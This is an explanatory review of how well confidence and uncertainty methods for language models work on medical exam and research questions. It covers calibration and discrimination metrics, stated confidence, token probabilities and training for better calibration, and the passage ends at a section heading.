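# How well uncertainty methods for language models work on medical, scientific and legal questions

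## What the studies measure and on which questions

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so fluency is not much of a guide to whether an answer is correct. Suppose a doctor asks a model which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient with a urinary infection, and it replies with a drug, a dose and a reason. The doctor has to decide whether to look the answer up. Looking up every answer would cancel the time saved by asking, but a doctor who never checks will sooner or later act on a mistake.

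Uncertainty methods are meant to inform that decision. Each one gives an answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Some papers instead report an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes in its output when asked, usually from 0 to 100. Token probability is the probability the model gave to a piece of text when it generated it. Sample consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with each other. Semantic entropy, a closely related method, measures how widely those answers spread over different meanings. Verification methods ask the same model or a second one further questions about the answer. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

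### Discrimination and calibration

To test a confidence score, a researcher needs the score for each answer and needs to know whether that answer was right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the score's actual values. Calibration is how closely the score matches the real rate of right answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

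The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the right answer and $s^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The second term counts a tie as half a win, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random, the convention in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025). The treatment of ties matters because models that state their confidence produce many of them.

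Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. A score of zero is perfect. The score depends partly on the bin boundaries, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that papers rarely justify their choice of boundaries.

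The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers 89 of 100 questions correctly and states 95% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where the average confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 0.89, so the ECE is 0.06, which looks like good calibration. The AUROC is only 0.5, the same as chance, because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. A reader therefore can't use the confidence to pick out the 11 errors.

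A different score rates 80 of the same 100 answers at 60%, and 79 of those are right. It rates the other 20 at 40%, and 10 of those are right. These ratings are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right, with an ECE of 0.33, but they are excellent for choosing which answers to check, because a person who looks up only the 20 low-scoring answers will find 10 of the 11 errors.

| Score given to 100 answers, 89 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
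|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 60% for 80 answers (79 right), 40% for 20 answers (10 right) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| The same two groups, relabeled 99% and 50% | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Relabeling doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays at 0.90 while the ECE falls almost to zero. It requires only a batch of questions with known answers to work out the new labels. Relabeling the constant score from 95% to 89% would bring its ECE to exactly zero, but the score would still be useless for finding errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both give this case as their reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

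In the Brier column, the constant score ranks ahead of the 60/40 score. Forecasters break the Brier score into a penalty for bad calibration, minus a term called resolution, plus a quantity that depends only on the model's accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy within each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy, so it is zero for a constant score. The 60/40 score has high resolution, but it ranks lower because its calibration penalty is even larger.

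*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in real data. The ECE was 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for a signal read from inside the model and 0.043 for a consensus signal based on the model's behavior. The gap between best and worst was too small to distinguish from chance, so the three signals looked equivalent on ECE alone, but the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of verbalized confidence. The ECE comparison is rough because each signal's pooled figure comes from a different set of questions.

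Some models do give nearly constant scores in practice. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 US medical licensing questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was right about 60% of the time. It stated a confidence above 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.52. Its calibration was also very poor, since its scores were near 100 and its accuracy was only 60%. If its accuracy had risen to 95% while it kept stating 100, its ECE would have dropped to about 0.05, but its scores would have been no more useful for finding the remaining errors. Calibration can therefore improve from one generation of models to the next just because accuracy rises.

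Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because a good ranking does not make the scores meaningful. That is fair for a reader who sees one answer and its score, but someone who has time to check only two hundred of a thousand answers needs the ranking. Clinical studies increasingly report both measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared models on clinical questions using semantic entropy, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC of those compared but some of the worst calibration.

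### The recurring question sets

Three public question sets turn up again and again in this literature.

| Question set | Where the questions come from | Size | Answer | Text supplied with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, English part | US medical licensing examinations, real and mock | 12,723, of which 1,273 for testing | One of four options | None |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate medical entrance examinations, real and mock | 193,155, of which 6,150 for testing | One of four options | None |
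| PubMedQA, expert-labeled part | Research articles, mostly with a question as their title | 1,000, of which 500 for testing | Yes, no or maybe | The abstract without its conclusion |

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built MedQA, described in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, which also has Chinese-language parts from mainland China and Taiwan. The English questions are long, averaging about 117 tokens, and many describe a patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip, and his urine contains white blood cells, but the culture is negative. The model has to choose *Chlamydia trachomatis* over lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. Answering such questions requires picking out the relevant findings and combining them. To stay within fair-use law, the team randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, which makes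 a blind guess somewhat more likely to be right.

MedMCQA questions are much shorter, averaging under 13 tokens, and cover 21 subjects from surgery to biochemistry (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, *MedMCQA*, 2022). A typical one, reproduced in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), asks which ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. The question gives a model little to reason from, so the model has to know the fact already. Pal and colleagues split the data by whole examinations, with mock tests in the training set and real papers in the development and test sets. They also removed near-duplicates from the development and test sets. Without these steps, a model could score well by having seen almost the same question in training.

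*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. In the statin study, 16% of treated patients developed the arrhythmia, compared with 33% of the others, and the correct answer is yes. MedQA and MedMCQA test what a model can recall and work out unaided, but a wrong answer on PubMedQA can also come from misreading the abstract. A confidence score that tracks gaps in knowledge may not track such misreadings.

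The "maybe" answers, 11% of the labeled questions, describe the state of the evidence. A model can be very sure, and right, that an abstract supports no firm conclusion, and such an answer should get a high confidence score. Answering "yes" to every question would be correct 55% of the time, which is a high baseline. A human annotator working without the conclusions reached only 78%, so some of the errors that a confidence score has to predict here are probably on questions where careful readers disagree.

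Similar dataset names can also be misleading. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses PubMedQA*, a 500-question variant of PubMedQA that leaves out the abstract, so the system has to find the evidence itself. A result on one version is weak evidence of how a method would perform on the other.

### How the model has to answer

The same exam question can be posed to a model in several formats, and the format affects both which answers count as correct and what the score measures.

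Bentegeac and colleagues told their models to reply with only a letter and a confidence number. This format allows automatic grading. It also puts the entire answer in a single token, so the probability of the token "C" is the probability the model assigned to option C. Few real users ask questions this way, but token probability is easiest to interpret in this format.

Testoni and Calixto had their models write a long answer that included the chosen letter in square brackets. A short script extracted the letter. In the 5 to 6% of replies that broke the format, a small language model matched the text to an option, and it agreed with human judgment in 92 of 100 test cases. If that rate holds, the script and the small model together mislabel fewer than one answer in 200, too few to matter much. A more serious problem is that the letter alone determines whether the answer is right, while the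 token-based scores cover the whole text. A model may give option C a very high probability and still have many ways to phrase the explanation, and each choice of words lowers the probability of the text. If token probability does well in a letter-only study and badly in a long-answer study, the two results may therefore not conflict.

Researchers can also remove the answer options and have physicians grade what the model writes. Two might grade each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. This is closest to how people use these systems, and it removes lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guesses on 12 questions will get about three right. A good method gives those three answers low confidence scores, and AUROC then penalizes the method because the answers are marked correct. Grading written answers requires judgment, however. For example, graders must decide whether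 "pneumonia" is correct when the reference answer names the bacterium. Physicians can do this, but slowly and at some expense. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reviews cheaper substitutes. Counting the words that an answer shares with the reference misses paraphrases, while a language model acting as judge can handle paraphrases but has its own biases. Grading mistakes affect both the AUROC and the ECE, because both are calculated as if the grades were correct.

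### Hallucination and the repeated error

Much of this research is called hallucination detection. Kang and colleagues use "hallucination" for statements that contradict known facts, claims invented without any basis, and answers that depart from the instructions or the supplied text. On an examination question, a hallucination is a wrong answer presented as correct.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out a narrower group of wrong answers, which they call confabulations. These answers are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes names the correct target, the G12C form of the KRAS protein, and sometimes the G12D form, so asking it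 ten times exposes the inconsistency.

Sampling a model repeatedly does not reveal an error that appears in every answer. If a misconception was common in the training data, a model may repeat it in every sample, with high token probabilities, and give 95% as its confidence when a user asks. Sample consistency is then 100% and semantic entropy is zero, as they would be for a fact the model has right. A treatment guideline that changed after training could produce the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such systematic errors. Kang and colleagues add that researchers can create agreement by accident if they use a low sampling temperature, a setting that makes output less random, because repeated answers become more alike but no more correct.

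It is still unclear how many errors are of the repeated kind. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a major share of errors, because a method suited only to confabulations predicted errors better than a detector trained to spot mistakes of every kind. But most of their evidence comes from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, and the share may well differ in newer ones.

Even a modest number of consistently repeated errors does damage. Suppose the earlier model, with 11 errors in 100 answers, gives all 89 right answers consistently, varies its answers on seven of the questions it gets wrong, and repeats the same wrong answer on the other four. Sample consistency then has an AUROC of 0.82, which is respectable in this field. A doctor who checks every answer that varied will catch seven errors but have no reason to check the other four.

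## Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Any model that takes a prompt can give a score, including commercial models whose token probabilities users cannot see, and a doctor can read it without knowing how the model produced it.

### Two ways of asking

In one-step elicitation, the model gives its answer and its score in the same reply. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had each model name the correct option and give all four options percentages that added up to 100. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked for a choice between two diagnoses and a single number from 0 to 100, which the prompt defined as the probability that the chosen diagnosis was correct on the information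 given.

Omar and colleagues' prompt has the model divide 100 points among the answer options, so a model that gives 60 to its choice has to give the other 40 to the remaining options. A prompt for a single number doesn't require this division. Scores from the two prompts are therefore hard to compare, even though both go up to 100.

In two-step elicitation, the researcher sends the model's answer back to it and asks for a rating. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, told the model that it was an experienced physician and asked it to explain its answer and pick an option. A second prompt repeated the first, added the answer, and asked the model to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain") and reply with only the score. The wording is awkward because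 the prompt asks for uncertainty on a scale where high numbers mean certainty. But a model that read the scale backwards would have had a huge calibration error, and none of the tested models did.

The model can also give its rating as a phrase instead of a number. The second-step prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range beside it. It also identifies the answer as the model's own earlier one, whereas Boie and colleagues call it only "the proposed answer" in their prompt.

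### Twelve models on licensing questions

Omar and colleagues started with 655 questions from the 2023 licensing examinations for internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each one twice, which brought the total to 1,965. Two physicians compared a fifth of the rephrased questions with the originals and found the clinical meaning unchanged. The total overstates the size of the test, because the three versions of each question are not independent.

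Seven of the 12 models show the range of results:

| Model | Accuracy, % | Mean confidence, % | When right | When wrong | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 1.7 |
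| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | 74.4 | 76.4 | −2.0 |

The paper's main result is a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence on the answers it got right, so weaker models tended to state higher confidence. Omar and colleagues calculated it across models and specialties, which counts each model several times, so the p-value of .001 overstates the evidence. Across the 12 overall averages the correlation is about −0.43, and 12 unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six. A doctor who uses a single model learns little from this result, because it compares models rather than the answers of one model.

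The last column matters more for that doctor. Averaged over the 12 models, confidence was less than two points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and in four models it was higher on the wrong ones. The abstract gives GPT-4o's 5.4 points as the largest gap, but the paper's table lists 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Both gaps are small compared with the spread of the scores. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If they were roughly bell-shaped, a gap of 5.4 points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

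*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) measured this directly by asking models for scores from 0 to 10, and found almost the same result. It reports an AUROC of 0.604 for GPT-4o, 0.600 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.626 for o1-mini, the best model tested.

Overconfidence was less common than this literature's reputation suggests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B were all underconfident on average, perhaps because they had to divide 100 points among four options. Qwen2-72B's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but its scores were nearly useless for finding errors because they differed by only two points between right and wrong answers.

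### Lower calibration errors in newer models

Boie and colleagues asked GPT-4o and five more recent models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two show the ECE each model would have had across all 2,000 questions combined if it had given every answer the same score.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Reported ECE | ECE if every score were 95 | ECE if every score were 100 |
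|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy and fifth in calibration, and Boie and colleagues conclude that an accurate model can still be overconfident. The last column suggests that Gemini rated almost every answer near 100. A model that rates every answer 100 has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemini's error rate was 0.096, and its reported ECE was 0.094. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 99.8.

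The low figures at the top of the table are harder to interpret. If the models had scored every answer 95, as in the earlier example of 89 right answers in 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE would have been about the same and GPT-5's would have been lower. (Boie and colleagues averaged the ECE across specialties, which would raise these fixed-score figures slightly.) So the results don't show how well the scores pick out errors, or whether they do at all. The paper reports no AUROC. A supplementary figure plots the scores of right and wrong answers separately, but the text doesn't describe how far apart they are.

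The specialty results have the same problem. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, which were also the specialties with the highest and lowest accuracy. Uniformly high confidence scores would produce this pattern, because the gap between confidence and accuracy widens wherever accuracy falls. Chance also contributes, since with 100 questions and an accuracy near 90%, a specialty's result can easily move three points either way. Averaging over models doesn't remove the variation due to which questions were chosen, because all six models got the same 100. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology is better represented in training data and that preventive medicine has more debatable answers, but they note that they did not control for difficulty or question style.

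If good calibration depends largely on high accuracy, it should be worse on harder material, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the first score the model stated had an ECE of 0.340, more than five times the MedMCQA figure. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had an ECE of 0.208. The cases include images and the prompts differ, so lower accuracy may not be the only reason, but an ECE of 0.06 on examination questions doesn't mean a model will be as well calibrated on other medical work.

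Nazzal's pilot found the reverse, poor calibration but useful scores. It used 36 invented patients with either probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive impairment from depression, and tested each with three versions of the prompt, for 108 scored trials. GPT-4.1-nano was right 93.5% of the time, but its mean confidence was only 78.4. Its ECE was 0.151, worse than any model in Boie and colleagues' table, and its AUROC was 0.876. GPT-5.5 made no errors and had a mean confidence of 78.6, so its ECE must have been about 0.21. Its AUROC was undefined because there were no wrong answers to compare.

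GPT-5 had the highest AUROC in that pilot, 0.919, but because its accuracy was 94.4%, this was calculated from just six wrong answers, some of which may involve the same patient under different prompts. GPT-5-nano made more errors and had an AUROC of only 0.644. GPT-5 looks much worse on neurology board questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found a correlation of −0.09 between GPT-5's confidence and its accuracy, and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5, neither distinguishable from zero.

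Later models show both patterns. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which covers reasoning and agent tasks, reports three pairs of results for Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence: an ECE of 0.025 with an AUROC of 0.851, 0.059 with 0.696, and 0.075 with 0.670. All three calibration errors would count as good, but only the first AUROC would be much help in deciding what to check. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 frontier models on 200 general questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types.

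*Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (2026), an AMIA conference abstract by Bowen Gu and colleagues, reports that calibration on medical predictions has improved as models have evolved, but gives no figures. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), adjusting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error of two strongly overconfident models. However, withholding low-confidence answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

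### Why stated scores run high

The usual explanations for overconfidence are the numbers models tend to produce, the way companies train them, and how each model uses the confidence scale. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Models state some confidence scores far more often than others. On children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, according to *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*. On China's nurse licensing examination, the four systems in *Performance of the Large Language Models* rated their confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 88% to 94% of their wrong answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, links this tendency to training text. Numbers are very unevenly distributed in The Pile, a large training corpus, and people writing English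 prefer multiples of 5 and 10. It is reasonable to guess that models imitate this text, but the similarity between the two patterns doesn't confirm that they do.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may make it more overconfident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of them when it had to give a number, 27% when it could abstain and 14% when it answered in words. The format alone had a large effect, but this result comes from one model and a scale that ended at 5.

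When a model expresses its confidence in words, readers have to know what those words mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions of uncertainty with the probabilities people attach to them, and found that models often use "possible" for answers that are much less uncertain than people would take the word to imply. Converting the models' words to the human probabilities still predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on MedQA, this method did about as well as semantic entropy.

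The case against training centers on instruction tuning, which turns a base model, a raw text predictor, into an assistant that follows instructions. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models, 30 open models in all, on eight non-medical classification tasks. The average ECE of stated confidence was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. However, base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while tuned models got only a description of the format, and the study found that the scores in examples change the scores a model gives. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, not causal.

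The way assistants are trained may explain this. Many companies use a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes work in which reward models gave negative rewards to hedged statements, which would teach an assistant to stop hedging. But the review cites a study in which confidence stated as a number became better calibrated after this training, while token probabilities became less well calibrated. The training may therefore affect stated numbers differently from verbal hedges.

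*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence scores to a circuit, a small set of components inside the model that pushes the stated number up. When the researchers substituted a different answer, the circuit responded to the new answer, largely regardless of whether it was correct. This fits Bentegeac and colleagues' finding that token probabilities had lower Brier scores than stated confidence in every model they compared, which means a model can contain better information about its errors than its stated confidence reflects. *Wired for Overconfidence* suggests that post-training strengthens the circuit but does not test this.

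Boie and colleagues' explanation is that each vendor's training leads its models to use the 0–100 scale differently. They say they did not test this, but other medical studies show large differences in how models use the scale. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, ChatGPT's confidence averaged 75 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, while Gemini's averaged 94 and 93. In the wrist study, GPT-4o mostly gave high scores when it reported a fracture and low scores when it reported none, as if it had been asked how likely a fracture was.

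A model that uses the lower part of the scale can look badly calibrated without being less informative. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.251 and Gemini Pro 3 had 0.083, but their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. To get a similar Brier score with much worse calibration, Claude must have been right more often, separated right answers from wrong ones better, or both.

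Changing the tone of the prompt did not help in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Criticism, praise and irrelevant text placed before the question each raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's token probabilities. Instructing the model to report those probabilities made no significant difference.

### Training models to state better scores

Since training may cause some of the problem, several groups have tried to use it as a remedy. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The model first answers a question. With the answer fixed, it states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a probability $\hat{p}$. The reward is $\log \hat{p}$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-\hat{p})$ if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p^*$, the expected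 reward is

$$p^{*}\log\hat{p} + (1-p^{*})\log(1-\hat{p})$$

which is highest when $\hat{p} = p^{*}$. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. Stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and stating 0.95 earns −0.93, because the rare confident mistakes cost so much. Bluffing doesn't pay, and neither does excessive modesty.

Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was trained on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and then tested, without further training, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

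| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

On MedQA, the untrained model's confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training raised AUROC to 0.66 and lowered ECE, while accuracy stayed near 51%. Some of the fall in ECE could come from the model stating lower confidence overall, but the rise in AUROC could not, so the training did carry over to medicine. The scores were still much weaker than on trivia. The medical content may not be the reason, since everyday questions in the same multiple-choice format did no better.

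This kind of training is less effective when a model gives the same few confidence scores almost every time, because reinforcement learning can reward only the scores the model produces. If a model almost always writes 95, training can rarely reinforce an answer of 40, even when 40 would receive a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes a preliminary stage that trains the model to use a wider spread of scores, with targets based on its own repeated attempts at each question. Calibration and discrimination both improved across 16 benchmarks.

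Results from models trained for medicine are mixed. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two small models to state their confidence on questions about medical images. On questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, where a doctor would most want a warning, the trained confidence scores still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Instead of asking a model to write a score, some developers build models that output a probability directly. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) did this for medical images and cut one measure of calibration error by up to two orders of magnitude, with similar accuracy on most tasks. For text, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) evaluated several such models on 1,273 questions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an AUROC of 0.895, far higher than the roughly 0.60 for GPT-4o's stated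 scores, though the two were tested on different questions. Of the 979 answers to which Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 0.90, 26 were wrong, or about one in 38. Another model, Solar Decide, got 110 of its 1,017 such answers wrong, or about one in nine.

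## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Ordinary language models also compute probabilities in order to generate text. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random draw. Some interfaces return these probabilities along with the text, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). Making a confidence score from them takes almost no extra computation, because it needs no second prompt or repeated answers.

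### From probabilities to a score

When a model answers a multiple-choice question $x$ with a letter $a$, the simplest score is the probability of that letter, $P(a \mid x)$. A researcher can use it as it stands or rescale the probabilities of the $K$ options so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values $q_1, \dots, q_K$ also have an entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options:

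$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log q_k$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and $\log K$ when $K$ options have equal probability. Suppose a model gives its chosen letter 70% on two questions. On the first, the other three options get 20%, 7% and 3%, and the entropy is 0.86. On the second, they get 10% each, and the entropy is 0.94. The chosen letter's probability is the same on both questions, but entropy also depends on how the remaining 30% is divided.

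An answer of $L$ tokens has $L$ probabilities, and the researcher has to combine them. Below, $p_l$ is the probability of token $l$ given the question and the tokens before it, and $H_l$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary at that position.

| Score | Formula | A confident answer has |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l p_l$ | a high value |
| Minimum probability | $\min_l p_l$ | a high value |
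| Probability of the whole answer | $\prod_l p_l$ | a high value |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \log p_l\right)$ | a low value |
| Mean entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l H_l$ | a low value |

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, about as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. When the model always takes its most probable token, the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability is called G-NLL.

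### Nine models on exam questions

In their letter-only test on US licensing questions, Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the raw probability of each letter. The nine models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier. The stated confidence and the letter's probability apply to the same answers, so question difficulty and grading cannot explain the difference between them.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of letter probability |
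|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The answer letter's probability did better than stated confidence in every model, by 0.14 to 0.26, and its worst result equals the best result for stated confidence. (The paper's text gives Phi-3-Mini's 0.71 as the lowest figure, but its table has GPT-3.5 at 0.70.) Stated scores came in multiples of 5 and mostly sat between 80 and 100, which left little room to separate answers. Letter probabilities varied more, and models often spread probability over several options when they were wrong.

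The values are much less trustworthy than the ranking. Letter probabilities cluster near 100%, perhaps partly because instruction tuning can push nearly all the probability onto one token. The cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers rounds to 100%, so a letter with a probability of 99% falls below it, in the group where only 66% of answers were right. Gemma 2-9B's letter probabilities had a Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by giving every answer 50%. GPT-4o scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.10 it would have earned by giving every answer 89%, its overall accuracy. Letter probabilities therefore need recalibrating before anyone reads them as the chance that an answer is right.

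The ranking stayed the same under most of the changes that Bentegeac and colleagues tried. Putting three solved examples in the prompt raised the AUROC to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for Llama 3.1-8B, and made no clear difference for the other models. Basic science and clinical questions gave similar results. Letter probability also beat stated confidence on Indian, Taiwanese and French examinations.

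The score was much weaker on 3,413 questions from mainland China, at least for small models. Its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Those models were also less accurate on these questions, and Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that they had seen too little Chinese text in training. On the US questions, the score also tended to work better in more accurate models. This makes small local models harder to use safely, because the score is least reliable in the models that make the most mistakes.

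Entropy over the options did no better than the letter's probability, with the same AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. When most of the probability is on one letter, little is left to divide among the other options, so the two scores rank answers almost identically.

Perplexity did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone in every model. For Llama 3.1-70B, it had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.84 for the letter. Bentegeac and colleagues defined perplexity as the product of $1/p_l$ over all the tokens in the reply, without averaging over length. The reply was about a dozen words long and included a fixed sentence and the stated confidence as well as the letter. A model could give its letter a high probability but split the probability for its stated confidence between 85 and 90, which would raise the perplexity. This probably accounts for some of the difference in AUROC.

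### Why long answers are harder

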